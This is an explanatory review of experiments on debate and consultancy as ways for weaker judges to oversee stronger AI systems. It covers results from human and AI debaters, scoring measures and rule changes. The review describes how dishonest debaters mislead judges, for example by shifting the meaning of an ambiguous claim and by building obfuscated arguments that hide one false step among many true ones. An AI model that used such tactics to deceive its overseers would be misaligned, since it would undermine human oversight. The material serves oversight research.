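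*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing ways of supervising very capable AI systems. It describes a hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current language models usually choose the correct answer on simple tasks, so the judge would usually be right. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust could therefore beat real oversight methods on accuracy even though it provides no oversight.

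Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead measure how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth. They run each protocol once with the system defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one, and define the agent score difference as

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer when the system defends it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer when the system defends that one. The two come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is zero and the system gains nothing by being truthful.

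The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose that OpenTrust leads to the right answer on 90% of questions. Under debate, the judge favours the right answer on 84% of questions and always gives the favoured answer a probability of 0.9. OpenTrust is more accurate, but its average agent score difference is 0, against about 1.49 for debate. Agent score difference suits developers who want to know what behaviour a protocol would reward in training. Someone who only wants correct answers from a system that is already honest might reasonably prefer accuracy. The two measures are much the same when identical debaters speak simultaneously, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the system is on.

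Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their benchmark on 100 mathematics problems for schoolchildren, each with one correct and one plausible wrong answer. No people took part; a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, judged arguments from three stronger models, two of which argued both with and without a calculator. For the reported results, they replaced the logarithms with twice the difference between the two probabilities, which gives a maximum score of 2. They also calculated an expected judge score, which measures how accurate the judge's probabilities would be if each model tended to argue for whichever answer brought it the higher reward. Expected judge scores closer to zero are better.

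| Protocol | Agent score difference | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, simultaneous, four turns | 1.423 | −0.142 |
| Debate, sequential, two turns | 1.387 | −0.151 |
| Debate, simultaneous, two turns | 1.383 | −0.158 |
| Debate, sequential, four turns | 1.366 | −0.156 |
| Judge alone | 1.235 | −0.238 |
| One argument for one side | 1.229 | −0.341 |
| Consultancy, best of four versions | 0.367 | −0.545 |

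Debate came first and consultancy last on both measures, but the order of the four debate structures is much less certain. The experiment found no significant difference between two and four turns, or between simultaneous and sequential speeches. The agent score difference was higher with extra turns in simultaneous debate but lower in sequential debate, and the bottom two debate structures change places on the other measure. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the experiment small and suggest that the problems may have been too simple for extra turns to matter. In the theory of debate, extra turns help only with harder classes of problem, so finding no difference on school mathematics is weak evidence that the number of turns will not matter on questions beyond the judge's ability.

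### Narrowing the choice

Experiments with people need far less data if they only have to produce a shortlist for later tests with AI systems, which Irving and Askell suggest as a fallback in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. With eight structures and the same correction for 28 comparisons, detecting a ten-point gap near the top takes about 510 judgments per structure, or roughly 4,100 in all. This is about a tenth of the number needed to resolve three-point gaps. Experimenters could drop the structures that are clearly behind and keep the near ties.

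AI systems can now produce the debates for the second stage, which saves the cost of finding and training human debaters. Human judges are still needed if people will judge the debates in actual use. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges and only 507 from people, and the two kinds of judge responded to debate differently. A large experiment with AI judges could therefore give a precise ranking that is wrong for human judges.

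If two debate structures are three points apart, choosing the worse one loses only three points, as long as the gap stays the same with AI debaters. But the gap might become much wider with AI debaters, and either structure could be ahead. Once an experiment with people has found a near tie, testing both structures with AI debaters would probably be more useful than collecting thousands more human debates to learn which is better.

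## What experiments with human debaters showed about debate structures

Up to 2022, several research groups had people debate under different rules. They learned about debate structures mostly by watching a dishonest debater win and then changing the rules to prevent it. Few of their experiments compared judges' accuracy under two sets of rules.

### Letting the judge ask questions

Irving and Askell's two expert debates differed mainly in how much the judge could participate. In one, the lay judge believed the liar after misreading the question, which was whether PP and BPP, two classes of computing problems, are probably equal. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the debaters had interacted with the judge as little as possible to avoid revealing who was lying, and this also kept the honest debater from noticing the misunderstanding.

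The later debate, in which the judge could interrupt, was about Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of N inputs makes a logic circuit output "true". The liar claimed a quantum computer can solve it in roughly N² steps, while the honest debater said the number of steps probably grows exponentially. When the judge asked what the difference was, the honest debater explained that for N = 100, N² is 10,000 and the exponential number is too big to write out.

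The deciding question was whether the liar's method was physically possible. The honest debater used their one permitted quotation from Wikipedia to show that the probabilities of all possible outcomes always add up to 1. The probabilities no longer added up to 1 after one step of the liar's method, and every judge sided with the honest debater.

Irving and Askell say that the transcript is not real data. Any benefit from the judge's questions may also depend on who is debating, since questions did not affect accuracy when AIs debated in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

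### Free-text debate

Barnes and colleagues ran a longer series of debates at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They settled on problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need little mathematics but confuse most people. One is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and becomes that weight of water when it melts. Two people who understood the physics debated in front of a judge who did not.

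At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The honest debater was supposed to find the flaw in the liar's argument and keep the debate focused on it, but the liar could often avoid addressing it. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly and its density varied. To avoid answering, the liar asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. Judges found it hard to remember which objections the debaters had dealt with, and both sides often ended up repeating the most persuasive part of their case.

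Liars could also gain an advantage by choosing a misleading way to break the problem down, so that a series of true claims led to the wrong answer. Barnes and colleagues had the impression that honest debaters did worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they presented their own. They therefore wanted a structure in which both debaters write at the same time, each making their own argument and attacking the other's.

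### Recursion on a single claim

To stop liars from changing the subject, Barnes and colleagues had each round focus on one disputed point from the round before. They call this recursion. A round went as follows:

1. Each debater supports their position with two to four claims, using no more than 250 characters.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument, again in no more than 250 characters.
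3. Each debater concedes or disputes the objections to their own argument.
4. One disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round.

The debate ends when no disputed objections are left or after a fixed number of rounds. The judge then decides the last dispute, and whoever wins it wins the debate. If the structure works, a liar has to defend a claim so narrow that the judge can see it is false.

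Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with prime numbers. The liar says there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says there are eight. They then dispute whether there are five or four primes up to 10, and then whether there are two or one between 5 and 10. The judge only has to settle this last question.

But "between 5 and 10" can include 5 or exclude it. To get five primes up to 10, the liar needs three up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two more between 5 and 10. If the second range includes 5, it contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the liar has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the liar has counted nothing twice, but the range contains only one prime, 7. Each step of the argument is true under one of the meanings, but neither meaning makes both steps true.

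This ambiguity became a serious problem once the debates used recursion. The liar asserts X and claims that X implies the wrong answer. If the honest debater challenges X, the liar gives it a weak meaning that is true. If the honest debater challenges the implication, the liar gives X a stronger meaning that does imply the answer but is false. A judge who focuses on one step may not notice the switch.

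In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because ice now fills underwater space that the air had occupied. But the ice and air together displaced just as much water before, so nothing spills over. The honest debater's attempts to explain this within the character limit did not work reliably. Barnes and colleagues expected the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than volume.

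### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues responded by letting debaters question an earlier copy of their opponent. When a debater makes a claim, the experimenters in effect save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later use a question of up to 200 characters to ask this copy what the claim meant. The copy does not know how the debate has gone since, so it cannot choose a meaning to suit later arguments. The opponent can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge any of the answers.

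In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copies whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If they usually answer "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water. If they usually answer "both", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If their answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge two conflicting answers. A liar can still refuse to answer clearly. Barnes and colleagues hoped the honest debater could deal with this by rephrasing the question or quoting the evasive answer to the judge.

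Experimenters cannot copy a person the way developers can copy an AI system, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes, one of which is backtracking. If a debater gives an answer that surprises the opponent, the debate returns to the round in which the unclear claim first appeared, the debater commits to a meaning, and both sides replay the debate from there. Backtracking depends on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back.

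The other substitute uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while their partners debate. Suppose Alice suspects Bob of changing what he meant by an earlier claim. Bob's partner comes in, reads the debate only up to that claim, and answers Alice's question about it. Bob answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the entire debate and both answers, and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. Bob therefore has a reason to write clear notes early, so that his partner will give the same answer he does.

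Barnes and colleagues had not tested the team method when they published it, and a reader soon found a weakness. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team that thinks it has less than a 50% chance of winning should make a challenge even if nobody has changed their story. In a later version, the teammate answers the cross-examination questions, and nobody has to guess.

Cross-examination also made debate more powerful in a mathematical model, but the evidence from human debates was informal. Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and was promising in several examples. They do not report how often judges were right with and without it.

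### Smaller repairs

By the end of 2020, the team had changed several other rules, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) lists each problem with its solution. When the liar's claims were each true but misleading together, the honest debater had no single claim to attack. The new rules let debaters dispute whether the claims support the answer. Liars had also been able to prolong a debate indefinitely by returning to the same question, so debaters now lost part of their score when they chose the topic of the next round. An honest debater who knows where the error is can choose the topic a few times and recover the lost points by winning, but a liar who keeps choosing it will find no error to win with.

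Another repair concerned probabilities. Suppose that the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and the liar gives it 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be the case, the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score debaters in a way that heavily penalises confident errors. With a logarithmic rule, the liar gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, when the claim is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, when it is false. On average the liar's score relative to the honest debater's is

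0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3 ≈ −0.09,

so exaggerating no longer pays.

### Obfuscated arguments

None of these repairs solved the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the structures all relied on the honest debater knowing where the liar's argument goes wrong. Barnes found a case where the honest debater didn't know this when she played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts further from one of two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The liar could argue that faster-flowing water has lower pressure, that higher pressure makes water squirt further, and that water must therefore squirt further from one of the pipes. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say which step was mistaken.

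Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but neither debater knows which. The liar then defends each claim in the same way with a new statement, which produces four claims, three of them true. After d rounds there are 2^d claims, with only one of them false. An honest debater who has to guess which branch to follow finds the false one with probability 1/2^d, which is less than one in a thousand after ten rounds.

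A judge cannot reject every long argument, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments for some of their physics questions and reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. Even a judge who was 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps would be only 74% sure of them all. The liar can also claim that an honest argument contains a hidden error, just as the honest debater can about a dishonest one. In both cases, almost every step the judge checks turns out to be correct.

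One reader suggested having both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote unsupported passages from the other's. Barnes and Christiano replied that this works, but only when the full argument is short enough to write down. Relying on it would therefore give up much of the original hope for debate, which was to check arguments too large for anyone to read.

In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk, Barnes said that the team's experiments had not robustly shown that liars can win this way. The team had constructed a number of these arguments, reviewed them and concluded that a practised liar could probably produce more, but had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the errors. Their conclusion therefore rests on a convincing theoretical argument, a set of worked examples and their own judgment.

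The same is true of the earlier steps. Barnes described the work to Filan as "fiddling around" with people who pretended to be AI systems, and thought "experiments" was slightly too strong a word for it. The team aimed for 90% correct verdicts instead of comparing structures statistically, and the two posts give no accuracy figures for the successive structures. The judges also changed along with the rules. Online workers gave poor verdicts, so the team began screening for people who answered all five reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Even if judges became more accurate, it would be hard to say how much of the improvement came from the rules.

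### One turn and two turns on reading questions

Researchers at New York University measured what the OpenAI team had mostly judged informally, though with much simpler debates. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and five times as much if that answer was wrong. The published collection has 2,944 arguments, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer to each of 1,472 questions.

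The judges were 194 online workers, and three of them judged each question. They had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, which was not long enough to read the story. One condition gave them only the story, another added the quotations, and a third added both the quotations and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for three groups of questions, which differ in how the wrong answer was chosen. Across these groups, judges were right on 62.5% to 70.2% of questions with the story alone, 72.3% to 74.0% with the quotations, and 67.7% to 71.7% with both the quotations and the arguments.

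Quotations therefore helped, and adding arguments lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.6 points. Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments did not improve accuracy. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. The writers had also argued without seeing each other's work, so nobody pointed out the flaws in a misleading case. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need rebuttals to be useful.

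They tested this in a follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). New writers replied to each of the original arguments. The researchers kept the 16 best of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges answered once after reading the opening arguments and again after the replies. For comparison, they answered other questions with quotations but no arguments. They could also abstain, and the researchers varied the payments so that abstaining made sense below either 60% or 75% confidence.

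| Payment scheme and judgment | Correct without arguments | Correct with arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60%, first judgment | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Abstain below 60%, second judgment | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Abstain below 75%, first judgment | 63.3% | 60.6% |
| Abstain below 75%, second judgment | 66.7% | 64.7% |

The figures in the lower half are smaller because judges abstained on about a fifth to a quarter of the questions. When the researchers excluded abstentions, neither arguments nor replies had a significant effect on accuracy. Under the stricter payments, judges with arguments were right 4.1 points more often the second time, but judges without arguments also gained 3.4 points, so the replies can hardly explain the improvement. With only 16 judges, the study could have missed a real difference of a few points.

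This is one of the few studies to compare two debate structures with human debaters, and it found no clear difference. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar result for AI debaters: judges were about equally accurate after one turn and after two. The match mildly supports the idea that relative results carry over from human to AI debaters, although two failures to find a difference do not show that the structures are equally good.

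Rebuttals may still be useful. Each reply in this experiment was a single short text by a writer who could not respond to the judge, and nobody narrowed the dispute down as in Barnes's debates. Parrish and colleagues also noticed that some questions, such as those about the mood of a story, had two defensible answers. No debate structure could have revealed a lie on those questions, because neither answer was clearly false.

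### Ought and factored cognition

Ought ran experiments with teams of people to test what it called factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a hard problem together even if each of them sees only a small part of it. Iterated amplification depends on this idea, which also matters for debates that narrow down to a single claim. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the head of Ought, said its early experiments were small and the participants already knew the research background. By late 2019, more than 60 people were taking part, for over 150 hours a week in total.

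In *What we do and why* (2019), Ought explains that it switched from having participants break down tasks to having them break down the evaluation of an expert's work. This brought the experiments closer to debate, since participants now had to judge whether someone else's answer was right.

In an experiment that Ought (2020) published the following January, participants evaluated short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. When they judged a claim without breaking down its argument, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Evaluations with one or two levels of breakdown did better across a range of settings. With two levels, participants were also more likely to find at least one probably invalid step in the argument for a false claim.

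These results are measured comparisons between methods, but they are fragile. Participants' judgments differed a lot, and the outcome depended on how Ought combined them. If combining the same judgments differently changes how well a method performs, its lead over another method may not hold with different participants either.

None of the experiments described here compared debate with amplification. Barnes told Filan that amplification is much harder to test with people. A problem divided into 30 parts needs 30 participants, because anyone who worked on two parts would know too much, while a debate needs only two debaters and a judge. The experiments do not rank the two schemes indirectly either, because Barnes and Christiano think obfuscated arguments limit both. In amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a breakdown that includes questions the AI system cannot answer.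 Telling such a breakdown from a good one may be impossible without checking every part.

### Rankings based on exploits

Experimenters mostly considered a debate structure better than the previous one if it stopped a trick that had worked under the old rules. In principle, such a ranking could carry over to advanced AI better than a measured difference in performance. If a new rule only removes some of the liar's possible strategies, it cannot lower the honest debater's chance of winning when both sides play as well as possible. This holds however skilled the debaters are and however often people used the trick.

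The rule changes removed some strategies but also had side effects, so a structure can prevent one exploit and still be worse overall. Recursion limited evasion, but it required debaters to make their points in a few short claims, which made it harder for the honest side to explain an ambiguity. Cross-examination might have given liars new ways to confuse the judge or force a draw. It also rewards debaters for being unpredictable to their opponent while staying consistent with copies of themselves, and Barnes and colleagues worried that this could make the training of AI debaters unstable.

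Barnes told Filan that she hoped to show why certain rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategies, which would be stronger evidence than a group of people failing to break a structure. Such an argument would have to cover strategies that people rarely use. In the comments on their post, Barnes and Christiano suggest that AI systems might be able to use obfuscated arguments even though people are not naturally good at them. Human experiments may therefore make debate look safer than it is. They may also undervalue cross-examination, which requires copies of a debater that people can only imitate.

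## Debate against consultancy, with human and then AI debaters

Judges answer more questions correctly after a debate than after consultancy with a single adviser. Researchers have tested this result with people as the debaters and again with AI systems. This work is the closest so far to a direct test of Irving and Askell's hope, although it doesn't compare one debate structure with another.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

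In Michael and colleagues' experiment with human debaters, judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The questions came from QuALITY, the collection of reading questions that Parrish and colleagues had used. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader got right with unlimited time, and they dropped any that could be answered from a sentence or two of the story. The judge saw the question and two answers, one right and one tempting but wrong, but never the story, which averaged about 28,000 characters.

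Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. Software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge could trust that they came from the story. A consultant had twice the allowance, so that the judge could read as much text per round as in a debate. Liars often took longer to write, so the judge saw neither speech until both debaters had finished.

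Parrish and colleagues had found no benefit from debate on questions like these. Michael and colleagues point out that in their own experiment, debaters had to answer criticism for as long as the judge wanted, and the judge could question them but could not skim the story. Any of these differences might explain their better result.

Michael and colleagues then read every session in which the judge had chosen wrongly, about 25 under each protocol. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a lying consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had left out helpful evidence from the story. They expect more skilled advisers to hide evidence better and more skilled honest debaters to find it more often. If so, debate's lead over consultancy should grow as AI systems improve.

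That prediction rests on about a dozen sessions of each kind. Michael and colleagues also concede that dishonest debaters would become more skilled. Some of the errors in debate were the judge's, and better debaters would not necessarily prevent them. In 38% of the failed debates the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round.

### The first AI debaters

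In the same study, Michael and colleagues gave the debating and consulting roles to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and kept human judges. Judges were right after 78% of the debates and 80% of the consultancies. Taken literally, these figures mean that the advantage of debate over consultancy seen with human debaters and consultants did not carry over to AI the first time anyone tested it.

The sample was too small to show a real reversal, though. With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the 95% interval around the two-point deficit runs from about −14.5 to +10.5, which just includes the ten-point lead found with people. A rough test of whether the lead changed when GPT-4 replaced people gives p ≈ 0.15. Michael and colleagues also introduced the conditions at different times, starting with debate in February 2023 and adding consultancy in June and AI debaters in July. The mix of participants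 changed over those months.

GPT-4 was a poor liar, which helps explain why consultancy did so well. Let h be the probability that a judge believes an honest consultant and d the probability that a judge believes a dishonest one. If half the consultants are honest,

accuracy = (h + 1 − d) / 2.

Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time, so an overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed honest ones about 88% of the time. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges believed it 74% of the time when it was honest and 13% of the time when it was dishonest. A judge who caught the model in a clumsy lie could tell that it was defending the wrong answer, but an honest consultant could never fully remove the suspicion that it was lying.

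GPT-4 also debated poorly. It quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. Judges rated it much lower for responding to its opponent. Michael and colleagues suggest that the difference between GPT-4 and people reflects skill, since judges were more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy when the debaters were more skilled. This is plausible, but neither difference was statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill.

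### Stronger AI debaters on the same task

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues repeated the comparison using a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote sixteen versions of each speech, and a copy that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies each lasted three rounds and produced at most 900 words. Twenty-one hired judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions about QuALITY stories. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read a transcript (p = 0.001) and when they also asked questions (p = 0.048).

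| Study | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | +10 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | −2 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | +10 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI | 76% | 54% | +22 |

Without help, human judges were right 60% of the time and AI judges 48% of the time. The human figure comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions.

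The ranking carried over from human to AI debaters (first and third rows of the table). Both accuracies also stayed close, each rising by only four points, so the comparison does not show that rankings carry over better than success rates. The two studies used different judges, questions and rules on length, so the close match may be partly luck.

The last two rows are closer to what Irving and Askell had in mind. When AI judges replaced human ones, accuracy fell by 12 points in debate and 24 in consultancy, but debate stayed ahead. Someone using the results with human judges to predict those with AI judges would have ranked the two schemes correctly but greatly overestimated the accuracy of both. But only the judges changed, whereas Irving and Askell's argument is about changing the debaters.

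GPT-4's weakness alone can't explain its failure in the earlier study. Khan and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 in their first trial, without choosing among several drafts, and human judges still did better with debate than with consultancy. Debate also did better in each of their other preliminary trials that included both protocols. Michael and colleagues mention that they may not have worked on GPT-4's instructions enough, and the earlier result may also have been due to chance.

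The reasons for judges' errors were similar with human and AI debaters. Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong verdicts. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not extract key evidence from a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest side chose its quotations badly. These were also the most common faults when people argued. This agreement is arguably better evidence than the matching ten-point leads, because a ranking is more likely to hold elsewhere if it arises for the same reason in both settings.

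Khan and colleagues also tested whether skill widens the gap. They made 20 debaters of varying skill from four language models, had them argue against each other, and rated each by how often it won. GPT-4 Turbo's rating was 141 points higher than the reference model's, which corresponds to winning about 69% of debates against it. As Michael and colleagues had predicted, GPT-4 Turbo was a more accurate judge when the debaters had higher ratings and a less accurate one when consultants were more persuasive.

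Human judges also did worse with debates between weaker models than with debates between copies of GPT-4 Turbo. But they did about equally well with two of the weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, whose ratings from AI judges were 139 points apart. People and AI judges apparently find different things persuasive, so a debater's rating from AI judges may not predict how it would affect people.

### Mathematics, code, logic and images

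All of these comparisons used stories that the judge could not read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that was hidden from the judge. Another five had text questions with nothing hidden, covering mathematics, logic, science and common misconceptions. The mathematics answers were short computer programs. The ninth task used college-level questions with pictures. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones, so no people took part.

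When the experimenters assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer, debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task. The evidence is least clear for the picture questions. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy significantly worse on these in their main discussion, but list them in an appendix as an exception to the significant differences.

They also let each judge answer directly, without a debate or a consultant. Any text hidden from the judge during debates was also hidden here. The table compares debate with this baseline.

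| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better than direct answering | Worse than direct answering |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the picture questions, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). On questions with a hidden text, every judge did best when it read the text.

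Consultancy came last almost everywhere, but the best protocol depended on the judge and the task. Debate helped judges on QuALITY but did not help Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and logic, so the QuALITY results alone would have been misleading. Khan and colleagues had already seen signs of this. On nine of ten standard tests, GPT-4 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered without a debate. Claude 2, a weaker model, gained nothing from reading debates between copies of GPT-4.

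Kenton and colleagues think training may explain some of this. Companies train language models to answer questions directly but seldom to judge debates, so the comparison may favour direct answering. No one had trained the debaters to win either, as developers would if they adopted debate. Even so, the contrast between the columns suggests that debate's advantage over an unaided judge came largely from giving the judge information they lacked.

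Debater skill also mattered less outside the original task. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters raised judge accuracy, but by less than Khan and colleagues had reported. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, accuracy varied little from one debater to another.

### Whether consultancy is a fair opponent

Consultancy may have lost so regularly because its rules handicap it. The experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, even if it knows the right one. An ordinary AI assistant would not do that. Kenton and colleagues say consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

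The assigned answers also limit how well consultancy can do as advisers improve. If a consultant were so persuasive that the judge always agreed, h and d would both equal 1 and accuracy would be 50%. Debate has no such fixed limit. With extremely persuasive AI systems, the claim that debate beats this kind of consultancy would therefore be a very modest absolute claim, that judges are right after more than half of debates.

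Michael and colleagues chose the design as a worst case for training on human ratings. If advanced systems come to argue for falsehoods, an experiment in which advisers always meant well would miss the danger. The design is reasonable as a stress test, but it does not show how debate compares with the methods developers would otherwise use.

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen itself, with open debate. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it would have chosen and an opponent has to defend the other. For the comparison, they used suitable sessions from the ones they had already run. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of the questions with hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with pictures.

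With hidden text, the order reversed and judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did better with consultancy. Judges tended to agree with the consultant, who was usually right, but they also usually agreed when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer. They were much better at noticing a wrong choice in a debate, although they also rejected some right ones.

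An invented example shows how the ranking of consultancy and debate can depend on how often the model chooses the right answer. Suppose judges reach the right answer after open consultancy 95% of the time when the model has chosen correctly and 20% of the time when it has not. After open debate, they do so 88% and 60% of the time, respectively. If the model chooses correctly on 88% of questions, consultancy gives 86.0% accuracy and debate 84.6%. If it chooses correctly on only half, consultancy gives 57.5% and debate 74%. The two protocols tie when the model chooses correctly about 85% of the time.

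Experimenters who assign right and wrong answers equally often therefore fix how often advisers argue for the wrong answer, and the ranking depends on that rate. Human-as-AI experiments have to set the rate somehow, because the people playing the advisers have read the story and would nearly always choose the right answer if they were free to choose. Such experiments can't show how often an advanced AI system would choose the wrong answer, whether by mistake or on purpose.

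For training, Kenton and colleagues care most about whether the judge notices a system's mistakes. They therefore consider open debate more promising than open consultancy, even where debate's overall accuracy was lower.

### A critic who may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the forced lying from both debate and consultancy. In their version of debate, a proposer writes a solution and argues for it, and a critic decides whether to agree or disagree. In consultancy, the proposer does the same, but there is no critic. In both cases, the judge sees the problem and the solution and has to say whether the solution is correct.

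The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which a solver works out the rule behind a few example grids and applies it to a new one. Software can check the answers to both. In every pairing, the judge was a weaker model than the one that wrote and criticised the solutions.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
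| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two differences were not significant. The gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, because the judge then did better with consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate.

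These points measure macro-F1, not accuracy. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct solutions that the judge recognises. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything does badly. If 60% of solutions were correct, such a judge would be right 60% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 37.5%, while a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time but have a macro-F1 of about 49%.

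A gain in macro-F1 could therefore arise just because judges approved solutions less readily. But the improvement seems real, because in the three pairings that benefited, judges' rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while their rate of rejecting right ones stayed roughly the same. Judges who had only grown more suspicious would have rejected more right solutions too.

Elasky and colleagues compared the pairings to find out why debate helped some and not others. In the three that debate helped, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic could add little. In all five pairings, a model could check solutions better than it could write them, so this was not enough to make debate help.

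The judges also used the critic differently. Elasky and colleagues examined transcripts to see whether judges who reached correct verdicts had checked the solution for themselves. In the successful pairings, judges had checked in 91% to 100% of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 67% to 82% of consultancies but in only 16% to 31% of debates, where it mostly summarised what each side had said. Debate might therefore fail with a human judge who only decides whether to believe the critic, even if the critic is far more capable than the judge.

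Later speeches did not measurably help judges. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening did as well as those who read the whole exchange, and gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. In these experiments, judges benefited from a single independent check rather than from the back-and-forth on which Irving and colleagues based their theory. Elasky and colleagues add that later speeches might still be useful in training, which they did not test.

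They also warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable, and the puzzles were much harder than the programming problems. The critic's advantage may therefore be a proxy for some broader difference in capability.

### How much the agreement proves

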